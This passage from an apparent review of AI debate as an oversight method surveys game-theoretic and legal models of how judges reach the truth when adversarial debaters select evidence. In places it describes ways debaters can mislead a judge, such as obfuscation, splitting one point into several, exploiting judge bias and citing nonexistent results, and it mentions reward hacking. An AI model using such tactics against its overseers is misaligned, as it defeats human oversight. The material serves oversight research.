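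Alice would do much better if she could make a claim about the total, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues. If she says that 60 of the 100 said yes when there was no majority, Bob has at least a one-in-six chance of exposing her by checking one of the 60 at random.

Other pieces of evidence look independent but aren't. Suppose a witness's statement multiplies the odds by 4. Two independent witnesses who say the same thing should raise a judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.94, but if the second is only repeating the first, it should rise to just 0.80. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes an AI system that sets an agent's stance by scoring the arguments in a discussion and adding the scores in log-odds. The system doesn't require a calibrated model of how probable each piece of evidence is. Adding scores makes a stance easy to trace, but a debater facing such a judge could gain by presenting one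 point as several, unless the scoring caught the overlap.

Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* offers some evidence on whether importance falls off as quickly as the digit-by-digit bound requires. Şimşek examined 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport. In each, the task was to say which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two houses will bring the better return. For each data set, Şimşek fitted rules that weight the objects' attributes and add them up. With attributes reduced to yes or no, only 17% of the rules on average had weights like 1, 0.5, 0.25, where each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones. In 32 of the data sets, fewer than 1% did.

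Even so, the full sum was usually unnecessary. Şimşek went through the attributes from the heaviest weight down and stopped at the first one on which the two objects differed. In the median data set, this attribute favoured the same object as the full sum in 85% of pairs, and in 96% when the attributes were yes-or-no. This is somewhat encouraging for short debates, but nobody had picked the attributes to mislead, and choosing between two objects is easier than estimating a number.

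*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* discusses scientific models in which the importance of different combinations of parameters falls by roughly the same factor from one to the next, much as in the halving weights. But a debater who could reveal only one parameter at a time might need many turns to settle even the most important combination.

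Kovařík and Carey conclude that both kinds of debate come close to the truth long before the debaters run out of things to reveal. Their bound supports this for the digit-by-digit version. For independent evidence, whether it holds depends on how each side's evidence is divided among its facts, and the survey is a counterexample. Kovařík and Carey concede that both cases are fairly restrictive, because people often can't tell in advance when further arguments will stop mattering. They leave open which real debates resemble which model, but guess that most lie between these cases and the worst ones, in which any new argument can overturn everything before it.

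More recent protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still need a condition of this kind, but they apply it to the argument instead of the question. Slight errors in the sub-claims must not change the conclusion. A vote among 99 papers can't meet Kovařík and Carey's condition with a useful value of L, because a single paper decides the answer in a close vote, but it can meet the newer condition whenever the vote isn't close.

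For an AI system that has written a large piece of software, the condition requires plenty of tests. Bob may doubt any one of them, but together they should still make it likely that the code works. Alice needs only one such robust argument, even if many fragile ones exist for the same claim. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, she loses, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish them from fragile arguments for a false claim.

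## A jury that takes chosen evidence at face value

Trial lawyers choose what a jury hears, much as debaters choose what a judge sees, and economists modelled this long before anyone proposed AI debate. In several of their models, the jury takes the chosen evidence at face value, as if it were a random sample. Whether such a jury still reaches the truth depends largely on what it costs each side to find evidence.

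### What silence reveals

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can withhold information but can't fake it. Sometimes competition isn't needed. Suppose a used car has a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the seller can prove that the car is at least any given grade, provided that's true. The seller of a grade 2 car proves that it is at least a 2 and doesn't mention grade 3. A literal buyer averages the grades that remain possible, 2 to 5, and expects 3.5.

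A strategic buyer asks why the seller proved only that the car is at least grade 2. The seller of a grade 5 car would prove the 5, because any weaker claim would group the car with worse ones. Once buyers expect this, the seller of a grade 4 car has no reason to hide the 4, and so on down the scale. The buyer can therefore read "at least 2" as "exactly 2", so a single self-interested seller is enough to reveal the car's true grade.

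This reasoning requires the buyer to know what the seller could have proved and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not always enough to inform a decision-maker who lacks that knowledge or sophistication. For example, two sellers who both want a high price would stop at 2. Competition helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A party who wants a low estimate will prove that the car fails standard 3, and then even the literal buyer arrives at 2. Whenever a literal judge's estimate is too high or too low, one of two opposed parties would gain from showing everything. But that party must be able to show everything, and a debater in a feature debate with too few rounds can't.

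A literal judge may be a fair approximation of real people. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) describes a laboratory test in which "anyone who understands sample selection can easily account for it". Essentially none of the subjects did so optimally, although their choices were far from random. They weren't listening to advocates, however, and jurors who distrust lawyers might do better.

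According to *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998), a court that wanted to correct for the parties' selection of evidence would need to know what evidence exists that nobody presented, how long each side searched and at what cost, and how likely various pieces of evidence were to turn up, which depends on the facts in dispute. The court would have to fill gaps in this knowledge with its own prior. The law sometimes forbids such a correction, as when a party invokes the privilege against self-incrimination.

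### Paying for every toss

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) shows how a jury can reach the truth even when it sees only part of the evidence and takes that part at face value. The paper models evidence as tosses of a coin. The jury has to estimate p, the probability of heads, which both litigants already know. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Each side tosses as often as it likes, pays c per toss, and shows the jury only the results that help its case.

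The jury has a *beta prior*, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown probability. A jury with this prior reasons as if it had already seen a heads and b tails before the trial. If the plaintiff shows h heads and the defendant t tails, the posterior mean is

m = (a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

Let S be the total in the denominator, and suppose the defendant must pay the plaintiff k × m. One more head raises m by about (b + t)/S², and one more tail lowers it by about (a + h)/S².

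The plaintiff needs 1/p tosses on average to get one head, so a head costs c/p. A tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). Each side stops when one more favourable result would be worth just what it costs:

plaintiff: k(b + t)/S² = c/p

defendant: k(a + h)/S² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

(a + h)/(b + t) = p/(1 − p)

The left side of the equation is the jury's odds and the right side is the true odds, so m = p. The jury's prior affects how much evidence each debater shows, but not the jury's final estimate. Rare evidence is harder to find, so the debater with the facts against it gives up sooner, and the jury sees heads and tails in roughly the right proportion.

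For example, if p is 0.6 and k is 250 times the cost of a toss, c, the two equations give S = kp(1 − p)/c = 60.

| Jury's prior | Estimate before the trial | Heads shown | Tails shown | Estimate after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.5 | 35 | 23 | 36/60 = 0.6 |
| 2 heads, 8 tails | 0.2 | 34 | 16 | 36/60 = 0.6 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.8 | 28 | 22 | 36/60 = 0.6 |

Froeb and Kobayashi say the jury reaches the right decision "as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence". Suppose the jury's prior is worth 2 heads and 40 tails. The defendant is then better off showing nothing, and the plaintiff stops after about 35 heads, with the estimate at 0.48 instead of 0.6. One-sided facts can also keep a litigant from producing evidence. If p is 0.99 and the prior is neutral (1 head, 1 tail), tails are so expensive to find that the defendant doesn't look for any. With no opposing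 evidence, the plaintiff has little reason to keep going, and the estimate stops at 0.94.

The method is also wasteful. In the first row of the table, the two sides together make about 116 tosses on average, which costs nearly half of the 250 at stake. One alternative is a neutral investigator who reports every toss. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two systems using a different model, in which the adversarial estimate depends on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence. Neither system is always better, because the parties know more but the investigator is neutral. In the coin example, a neutral investigator who made the same 116 tosses and reported the share of heads would miss p by about 0.04 on average. The litigants know p from the start and convey it to the jury through their spending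 decisions.

### Charging for the search

Now replace the price with a cap, as in feature debate, and let each side show exactly N favourable tosses. The jury sees N heads and N tails, and its estimate is

(a + N) / (a + b + 2N)

This formula doesn't contain p, so the jury reaches the same estimate whether 40% or 60% of tosses come up heads. As N grows, the estimate approaches 1/2. The survey of 100 respondents had the same problem.

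Charging for evidence can therefore give the jury information that it wouldn't get under a cap on the results shown, but only if the charge applies to tosses. If tossing were free and each side paid c for every result it showed, a head and a tail would cost the same, so the two stopping conditions would give a + h = b + t and the estimate would be 1/2 for every p. A cap works fairly well if it limits the tosses rather than the results shown, because a side limited to 60 tosses will have fewer favorable results to show when the facts are against it. The table compares the four rules for a jury whose prior is worth 2 heads and 8 tails, with k again 250 times the charge.

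| Rule | Estimate if p = 0.4 | Estimate if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| each side shows exactly 20 favourable results | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| each side pays for every result it shows | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| each side may toss 60 times | about 0.37 | about 0.54 |
| each side pays for every toss | 0.40 | 0.60 |

This limits how much the coin-toss result can help AI debate. The debaters in a feature debate see the whole world from the start, so a rare favourable fact is as easy for them to produce as a common one, and a penalty for each revealed feature wouldn't recover the information that the cap hides. A designer would have to penalise debaters for searching for evidence, perhaps according to how much computation they use. Even that would help only if the side that is wrong has more trouble finding favourable evidence.

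Charging for the search also stops the payoffs from adding up to zero, since both sides lose whatever they spend, so they would rather agree on an outcome beforehand. Gong and McAfee study such agreements in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, using an earlier version of Froeb and Kobayashi's model. When both parties know p and each pays its own legal costs, they settle for p times the claim, which is the unbiased amount. If the loser must reimburse part of the winner's costs, as under the English rule, the settlement favours the side that is more likely to find favourable evidence.

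### Unequal costs and stakes

The derivation assumed that both sides pay the same for a toss and have the same amount at stake. Without these assumptions, the same two equations give

odds of m = odds of p × (defendant's cost / plaintiff's cost) × (plaintiff's stake / defendant's stake)

If a toss costs the defendant half as much as the plaintiff, the jury takes true odds of 1.5 to be 0.75, and its estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.43. The jury can't detect the error, because a weaker case with equal costs would produce the same proportion of heads.

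Daughety and Reinganum find a bias in the same direction in a more elaborate model. Each litigant consults one expert after another and presents only the most favourable opinion. The court combines the two submissions by a fixed rule that treats both sides alike, but the outcome favours whichever side can search more cheaply.

Daughety and Reinganum also explain how the two sides' stakes can differ in a trial that settles liability first and damages second. A defendant who loses the first stage pays the award plus the costs of the second stage, while a plaintiff who wins it receives the award minus those costs. Suppose the award is 250 and the second stage costs each side 50. The defendant then has 300 at stake in the first stage and the plaintiff only 200. In the coin-toss formula, this turns odds of 1.5 into even odds, so the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.5. They think that most of these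 biases favour the manufacturer when a consumer sues over a faulty product. Taxes or subsidies on evidence could correct the biases in principle, but a court generally lacks the information to set the right amounts.

A zero-sum score gives two AI debaters equal stakes, but one answer may still take more work to support than the other for reasons unrelated to its truth. If so, the same bias could appear.

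### Biases that survive

Froeb and Kobayashi's model treats a jury's prejudice as imaginary coin tosses that the jury saw before the trial. The side that the prejudice favours can present that much less evidence, so the prejudice cancels out. Farmer and Pecorino raise two objections in *Does jury bias matter?* (2000).

A jury's prior can affect which cases reach it. If the prior is worth 8 heads and 2 tails, a plaintiff with a weak case, where p is only 0.1, can file the suit and make no tosses. The defendant then shows about 32 tails and stops, which leaves the jury's estimate at 0.19, nearly twice p. Farmer and Pecorino find that strong priors tend to worsen the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants contest.

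The other objection is that prejudice may take a different form. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes Farmer and Pecorino's alternative as a multiplicative bias, whereas the original model's is additive. Suppose the jury counts every head the plaintiff shows as two. Each of the plaintiff's tosses then has twice the effect, as if its cost had halved. The jury's odds are twice the true odds, so a p of 0.6 leads to an estimate of 0.75. The defendant can't cancel this bias, because it applies to each new head as well.

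Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who updates correctly from a wrong prior, but this covers only additive bias. A judge who gives too much weight to confident language, for example, has a multiplicative bias, which more evidence from both sides won't correct.

Botelho's own model replaces the literal jury with a court that is itself a player. The case concerns what share of a manufacturer's items are defective. Each litigant samples one or two items and reports how many were defective. The court can believe one litigant, combine both reports, rely on its prior, or test one or two items itself. Botelho solved the game numerically for nine combinations of the true share and the court's prior, assuming that the litigants know the true share.

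The true share did not affect the court's final estimate. Whether the true share was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the court's estimate was 0.17 with a prior mean of 0.2, 0.50 with a prior mean of 0.5, and 0.83 with a prior mean of 0.8. When its prior mean was 0.2 or 0.8, the court relied only on the litigant whose report agreed with its prior.

Botelho concludes that the optimistic results of Milgrom and Roberts and of Froeb and Kobayashi are highly sensitive to how the decision-maker interprets reports. That may be so, but her model also changes the cost of finding favourable evidence. Her court can verify how many items a litigant sampled but not what the tests found, so a report of two defective items costs the plaintiff the same whether defects are rare or common. The true share of defective items then does not affect what informed litigants do, so no court could recover it from their reports. Her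 result is therefore at least as much about what happens when favourable evidence is no longer costly to find as about courts that choose whom to believe.

Botelho also considers litigants who are unsure of the true share, some of whom report evidence against their own side. For example, when the court expects many defects, a defendant may report that both sampled items were defective, because the court might otherwise dismiss the defendant's report and listen only to the plaintiff. Litigants never have a reason to do this before a literal jury.

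### Choosing between two readings of the same evidence

Litigants can also mislead a court without selecting evidence. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a case in which everybody has already seen all the evidence and the litigants compete over what it means. Each offers a probability distribution that could have produced the evidence and whose mean is the amount of damages. The court awards the damages from whichever distribution seems to make the evidence more likely.

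If the court can compare the two likelihoods perfectly, both sides propose the most likely model. A plaintiff who claimed more would lose to a defendant who made a slightly lower, more plausible claim. For the same reason, both answers in a feature debate move towards the estimate that the judge will reach.

A court that sometimes misjudges the likelihoods weakens this pressure, because an exaggerated claim now has some chance of winning. Froeb and colleagues work through a case with two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most likely model puts damages at 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the average award is

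0.43 × 0.507 + 0.57 × 0.253 = 0.362

The average slightly favours the plaintiff, although the plaintiff's claim is less likely and further from 0.349. There is more room to exaggerate upwards because the evidence is nearer the bottom of the scale. The plaintiff also proposes a distribution with about twice the variance of the defendant's, in effect arguing that the evidence doesn't prove much, which Froeb and colleagues call an obfuscation strategy.

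The court always awards one of the two claims, so its error in any single case is much larger than the bias of 0.013. The award is 0.158 too high when the plaintiff wins and 0.096 too low when the defendant wins. The bias and both errors shrink as the court gets better at comparing likelihoods or as the amount of evidence grows.

In this model, litigants exaggerate because a larger claim brings a larger prize. AI debaters who earn a fixed reward for winning don't have that motive. If the judge usually recognises the more likely reading, even if unreliably, a debater has the best chance of winning by proposing the most likely one.

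## Judges who announce a decision rule in advance

A judge who knows that debaters select their evidence can announce before the debate which facts will win against which others, instead of taking the evidence at face value. The debaters then choose what to show with this rule in mind, and the judge can draw conclusions from what they leave out. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which such a rule leads to far fewer mistakes than taking the evidence at face value, and so do Heckett and Conitzer.

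### Five reports and time for two

In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, an expert has compared the programmes on two television channels, A and B, and written a report for each of the five weekdays. Alice argues that channel A is better, and Bob argues for channel B. Both know all five reports. The judge knows none, and wants to choose the channel that is better on most days. Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. The debaters may quote only reports that favour their own channel, and a debater with nothing to quote loses. The judge has time for two quotations.

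If a literal judge hears one quotation from each side, each side has one day in its favour. The other three reports are as likely to favour A as B overall, so the judge can only toss a coin. This happens in 30 of the 32 combinations. In the other two, one debater has nothing to quote. The judge therefore makes 15 mistakes on average, only one fewer than if the judge tossed a coin every time.

If Alice makes both quotations, a literal judge counts two days for A and three unknown days, and so assigns a probability of 7/8 to A being the better channel. Alice therefore wins whenever she has at least two reports to quote, and the judge is wrong in the ten combinations where she has exactly two.

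The judge can do better by announcing that both quotations must come from the same part of the week, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. If A is better on at least three days, at least two of those days fall in the same part, so Alice can always win when she should. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favour A and both come from the same part, which happens in four combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker does better.

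If both debaters quote at the same time, the judge can treat the week as a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and let Bob win if his day is next to Alice's. In ten combinations, neither debater has a quotation that is sure to win, so each has to guess what the other will choose. The judge is wrong half the time in these ten, which gives five expected mistakes, and no rule for simultaneous quotations has fewer. The best arrangement is for Bob to hear Alice's quotation before he replies.

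| Who quotes | Mistakes of a literal judge | Mistakes under the best announced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, twice | 10 | 4 |
| both, at the same time | 15 | 5 |
| Alice, then Bob | 15 | 3 |

### Why one reply is stronger than another

This is the rule that leads to only three mistakes:

| Alice quotes the report for | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
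| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A is better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. Alice quotes Tuesday's report. Bob can rebut it only with Wednesday's or Friday's, but both favour A, so Alice wins, which is the correct result. Her choice of opening matters, because Bob could have answered Wednesday's report with Thursday's.

Now suppose A is better only on Monday and Wednesday. If Alice quotes Monday, Bob replies with Tuesday, and if she quotes Wednesday, he replies with Thursday. Bob wins either way, which is again the correct result.

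The rule gives the wrong result in three combinations. Alice wins when she should lose if A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, because Bob lacks the one reply that would beat her. She loses when she should win if A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob has a winning reply to each of those days.

When Alice quotes Tuesday, Bob must in effect show that B is better on Wednesday or Friday. If he can't, A is better on all three days, and the judge knows who has the majority after hearing only two reports. Thursday is therefore a weak reply to Tuesday, even though its report matters as much as any other, because Bob would have quoted Wednesday or Friday if he could. Quoting Thursday does win if Alice has quoted Wednesday.

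The best rule can even favour whoever speaks first. Alice wins if she quotes Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday, and she also wins if they quote those days the other way round. Neither day beats the other in both orders, which seems inconsistent, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one such pair of days. An optimal rule has at most eight winning replies in total, and there are ten pairs of days, so in at least two pairs neither day is a winning reply to the other.

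Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they would find most persuasive. In one question, the students had to argue that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels. In the television example, 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday to Thursday as a reply to Tuesday.

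These choices fit the idea that people expect a nearby reply and take a distant one as an admission. But the groups were small, and the students said what they would argue, not what had convinced them. A nearby reply may also just sound more relevant. The optimal rule doesn't depend on the order of the weekdays either. Swapping Wednesday and Thursday throughout the table gives an equally good rule, in which Thursday is the stronger reply to Tuesday.

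If Alice may also make claims, the judge can avoid mistakes altogether. Alice names three days on which she says A is better, and Bob wins only if he can quote a report that contradicts her about one of those days, so the judge has to hear only one report. This is a small version of the challenges that Shah proposed for feature debate.

Announced rules could also fix two of the failures of feature debate without any such claims. When the question is whether ten facts are all true, the judge can announce that "yes" wins unless Bob reveals a false fact, so one turn is enough. When the question is whether the number of true facts is odd or even, the judge can announce that a debater loses by revealing something irrelevant while any of the ten facts is still hidden. With seven turns each, the debaters then have to reveal all ten. Both rules require the judge to know which facts are relevant.

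### When many more facts matter

*Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, extends the one-speaker version to larger numbers of facts. Suppose 21 facts matter, the majority decides, and Alice can show three. A judge who accepts any three favourable facts is wrong almost half the time, because Alice nearly always has three. A judge who instead names one fact in advance and asks Alice to show that it favours her is wrong 41% of the time. The second judge makes fewer mistakes despite seeing less evidence, because Alice can't choose the fact. Chevaleyre and Maudet prove that if the judge names a single set of facts for Alice to show, the best set always contains just one fact.

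The judge can also divide the 21 facts into seven groups of three and ask Alice for one group in which all three facts favour her. Chevaleyre and Maudet found an error rate of 21% for this rule in their experiments, though counting all the combinations gives 27%. Alice can choose among seven groups, but she is much more likely to have a complete one if most of the facts favour her. A rule like this lets the judge gauge how many facts a debater has to choose from while seeing only a few of them.

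### Four examples against four

Heckett and Conitzer use this principle in a debate between two economists. A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually accompanied higher or lower productivity. A list of 200 historical periods in various countries includes 40 such increases. The politician expects 32 of them to support one side and 8 to support the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Each economist submits four supporting examples, and the politician has time to check all eight examples. An economist who submits a false example loses.

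Both economists can easily find four true examples. A literal judge sees four examples on each side and has to toss a coin. But the politician could announce a preference for examples from countries whose names have seven letters. This rule works because the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, so the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit.

A more systematic version ranks every possible set of four periods in random order. There are about 65 million of them. The politician publishes the ranking before the debate, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. One economist can choose from 35,960 sets of four (the number of ways to pick 4 examples out of 32), while the other has only 70. Among these 36,030 sets, each is equally likely to have the highest rank. The expected error is therefore the chance that the top set belongs to the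 economist with fewer examples:

70 / 36,030 = 0.0019, or about 0.2%

Showing more examples helps because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the economist with 32.

| Examples each economist submits | Sets available with 32 examples | Sets available with 8 examples | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

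The method is less accurate when the evidence is more evenly divided. With four examples each, the expected error rises to 15% if the 40 increases split 24 to 16, and to 39% if they split 21 to 19.

Announcing a decision rule in advance also works on the survey where the literal judge failed, in which 60 of 100 respondents say yes and 40 say no. If each debater submits ten responses and the judge has ranked all possible sets of ten, the debater with 60 to choose from wins 98.9% of the time.

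But to get this result, the debater with 60 responses would have to search 75 billion sets for the best one, and the opponent 850 million. If each could examine only a million sets, picked at random, both would be equally likely to find the higher-ranked set and the advantage would disappear. Heckett and Conitzer leave open the question of when debaters can be expected to respond well to a rule too large to write out.

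Glazer and Rubinstein describe an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty that also depends on an arbitrary order. A single speaker has several equally informative signals and can show only one. Under the best rule, the judge puts the signals in order and takes the speaker's choice to mean that all signals earlier in the order were unfavourable.

### If the debaters know each other's options

The economists don't need to know each other's examples to play well under a ranking, since each submits their highest-ranked set. If they do know each other's examples, the politician can use a more accurate rule, which Heckett and Conitzer call *highlighting*. Before the debate, the politician marks a random 0.45% of the sets that each economist might submit. A marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, one from each economist, the politician tosses a coin in advance and publishes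 which set wins.

The stronger economist, who has 32 examples, will have about 162 marked sets on average, and the weaker one will usually have none. If the weaker economist does have one, the stronger needs only one set that won the coin toss against it. With 162 sets, the chance that all of them lost is 1 in 2¹⁶². If the weaker economist has several, the stronger needs one set that beats them all, and will still probably have one. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician can keep the overall error below 0.0035%, or about one debate in 29,000, compared with one in 515 under the random ranking. But the stronger economist can pick the right set only by knowing what the opponent might submit, as debaters who see the whole world would in feature debate.

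The same difference appears in the general results. Let r be the number of options available to the side that should win, divided by the number available to the other side. If the debaters don't know each other's options, a random ranking keeps the error to 1/(r + 1), and in some debates no rule can bring it below 1/(2r). If they do know, the lowest possible error falls faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of r as r grows.

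When the debaters don't know which options their opponent has, giving the right side more options can make the judge less accurate. Heckett and Conitzer construct a debate modelled on rock-paper-scissors. The side that should lose has one of the three moves, and the side that should win has the move that beats it. The judge scores the moves as in the usual game and is never wrong. If the side that should win gets all three moves instead, it no longer knows which one the opponent has, and the judge is wrong at least one time in six under any decision rule.

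Heckett and Conitzer also ask whether a judge can tell if a perfect rule exists, given a list of possible situations and what each debater could submit in them. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Calculating the error of a given rule is easy by comparison. The NP-completeness result matters little in the economists' setting, where a rule drawn at random is already almost perfect. It matters more when both sides have similar numbers of options and the judge has to look for a rule that fits the particular case.

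### Would the judge keep to the rule?

A judge who announces a rule may later be tempted to break it. After the debate, the judge could infer from the debaters' choices that the rule gives the less likely answer. If the debaters expect this, they will ignore the announcement and base their choices on how they expect the judge to decide.

In the television example, the judge has no such temptation. Suppose Alice quotes Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday. A strategic judge reasons that Bob would have quoted Tuesday if he could, so Monday and Tuesday favour A and Wednesday favours B. A has a majority in three of the four possibilities for Thursday and Friday, so the probability that Alice is right is 75%, and she wins under the rule. If Bob replies with Tuesday instead, the judge can infer that Alice had no winning opening. Only one of the five combinations that fit this gives A a majority,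 so Alice has a 20% chance of being right and loses under the rule.

The politician also has good reason to keep following the ranking after the debate, because an economist who submits a very highly ranked set probably had many sets to choose from.

The announcement is still useful because the judge can use it to tell the debaters which pattern to follow, and the same debate can otherwise settle into a worse one. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a pattern in which Alice quotes the first day that favours her, Bob quotes the next day after it that favours him, and the judge infers that every day they skipped favours the other side. Each does the best they can given how the others behave, but the judge makes seven mistakes instead of three. For example, if A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, Alice quotes Monday and Bob quotes Wednesday. The judge correctly infers that Tuesday favours A, counts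 two days to one, and wrongly chooses A.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, consider the problem with a single speaker. A television producer is looking for a guest with strong political views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can pass as either, and 30% have nothing to say. A producer who interprets statements literally reasons that anyone who sounds like a dove has only a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40% chance of being one. The same goes for hawks, so the producer rejects everybody and is wrong about the hawks and doves, who make up 40% of the candidates. If the producer instead commits to inviting anyone who expresses a clear view, the producer is wrong only about the pretenders, who make up 30%.

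The producer has no reason to break this rule if half the pretenders pose as hawks and half as doves, because someone who sounds like a dove then has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15) = 57% chance of being genuine. If all the pretenders posed as doves, the producer would do better to reject anyone who sounded like one. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with a finite number of possible situations, one speaker and a yes-or-no decision, the judge could keep to any optimal rule in this way.

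This is no longer true with a third option. Their counterexample can be described as a used-car sale. The car has a 40% chance of being good and is otherwise defective. A seller can prove that a car is defective but not that it is good. The buyer can pay a high price, pay a low price or walk away, and sellers prefer these outcomes in that order. The buyer gains 1 by paying a high price for a good car or a low price for a defective one, loses 1 by paying the wrong price, and gets 0 by walking away.

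Suppose the buyer commits to paying a low price if the seller proves a defect and to walking away otherwise. Owners of defective cars will then show the defect, and the buyer gains 0.6 on average. But a seller who shows nothing must now have a good car, so the buyer would like to break the rule and pay a high price. If sellers expect that, owners of defective cars will also show nothing. A buyer who can't make a binding commitment gains only 0.2 on average.

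Other economists have looked for general conditions under which commitment is unnecessary. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, find natural conditions under which a judge facing one informed party gets the same result with or without commitment. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, prove that commitment is unnecessary in a class of problems with several informed parties. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that when there is one informed party with a finite number of strategies, a judge gains nothing from commitment if small changes to the best rule would leave the judge only slightly worse off. He also gives an example where a tiny change to the best rule makes the informed party stop disclosing evidence, and commitment helps.

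Committing to a decision rule may be easier for the judge in an AI debate than for a politician, because software can apply a fixed rule. But in a debate with several turns, the judge can't apply a rule that rewards or punishes Bob for how he would have answered an opening that Alice never made. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds hold when the judge can't enforce every rule.

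### What the judge has to know beforehand

The television rule is optimal only if all 32 combinations are equally likely. Suppose channel A has a popular series on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and channel B has one on Tuesday and Thursday. Then the most likely combination is the one where Alice should win but loses under the rule. A judge who knew the schedules could swap some of the days in the table, but one with the wrong prior would announce the wrong rule.

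The politician needs to know less if the ranking is random. If the politician draws a new ranking for every debate, the expected error is 70/36,030 whichever examples the economists have, so the politician only has to know that the side with more examples should win.

That assumption can fail, because a ranking reflects how many options a debater has, not how strong they are. Suppose one fact of strength 3.0 favours a used car and five facts of strength 0.2 each count against it. From even odds, all six facts give a probability of 0.88 that the car is good. But if each debater shows one fact and the judge has ranked the six at random, the debater arguing against the car wins five times out of six. Debaters could also create more options by dividing one example into several, such as a 20-year period into four shorter ones. The politician prevents this by fixing the list of 200 periods in advance.

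Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, consider a judge who knows even less. This judge faces a single speaker and knows neither what the speaker wants nor all the information the speaker could provide. They find that under each of several standards for guarding against bad outcomes, the best rule is a *quota rule*, which fixes in advance how often the judge will make each decision. Such a rule suits a judge who makes many similar decisions better than one who settles a single debate.

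### Verdicts that look arbitrary

The decision rules that lead to the fewest mistakes are hard to justify to anyone who reads the debate. Bob could lose because he answered a report about Monday with one about Wednesday, although both reports are equally good evidence. An economist could lose because a set of four sound examples was 30 millionth in a random list.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that this is why nobody uses such rules. They argue that, in practice, people have to be able to state a rule in ordinary words. Suppose the rule for the debate about capitals can only distinguish Far Eastern cities (Bangkok and Manila) from the other three. The best debate rule then requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, compared with three for the best rule of any kind.

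Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, also consider rules stated in other vocabularies. If the five facts lie in a row and the rule may refer only to neighbours, the best rule requires Bob to answer with a neighbour of Alice's fact, and the judge makes five mistakes. If the rule may require only that Bob's fact rank above or below Alice's, the judge makes ten mistakes even under the best rule.

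If Alice speaks alone and is asked for two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four mistakes, and this rule is as easy to state as the one that leads to seven. In this model, Bob's reply improves the judge's decision only if the rule can specify which individual facts answer which. A judge who has to explain the rule in terms of these groups makes fewer mistakes without Bob's reply.

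Some current debate systems use fixed rules that fit in a sentence. In one protocol in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI judge decides whether Alice's answer to a mathematical question is correct. The judge's instructions let Alice use standard undergraduate results without proof, but if she relies on an advanced theorem or a published solution without proving it in full, the judge must count her solution as incorrect. The instructions warn that she might cite results that don't exist. Under this rule, Alice can lose with a correct answer because she cited a real theorem without proving it, but the judge doesn't have to check whether the theorem exists. The judge still decides which results count as standard, so Alice can't always know in advance what she will have to prove.

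## Experiments in which judges revise their beliefs during a debate

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model starts from the correct prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and sees only true facts, which come from debaters with strictly opposed rewards. None of these four conditions is guaranteed with real judges. Experiments usually enforce some of them and relax others, which is one reason their results differ so much.

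### What an honest probability is worth

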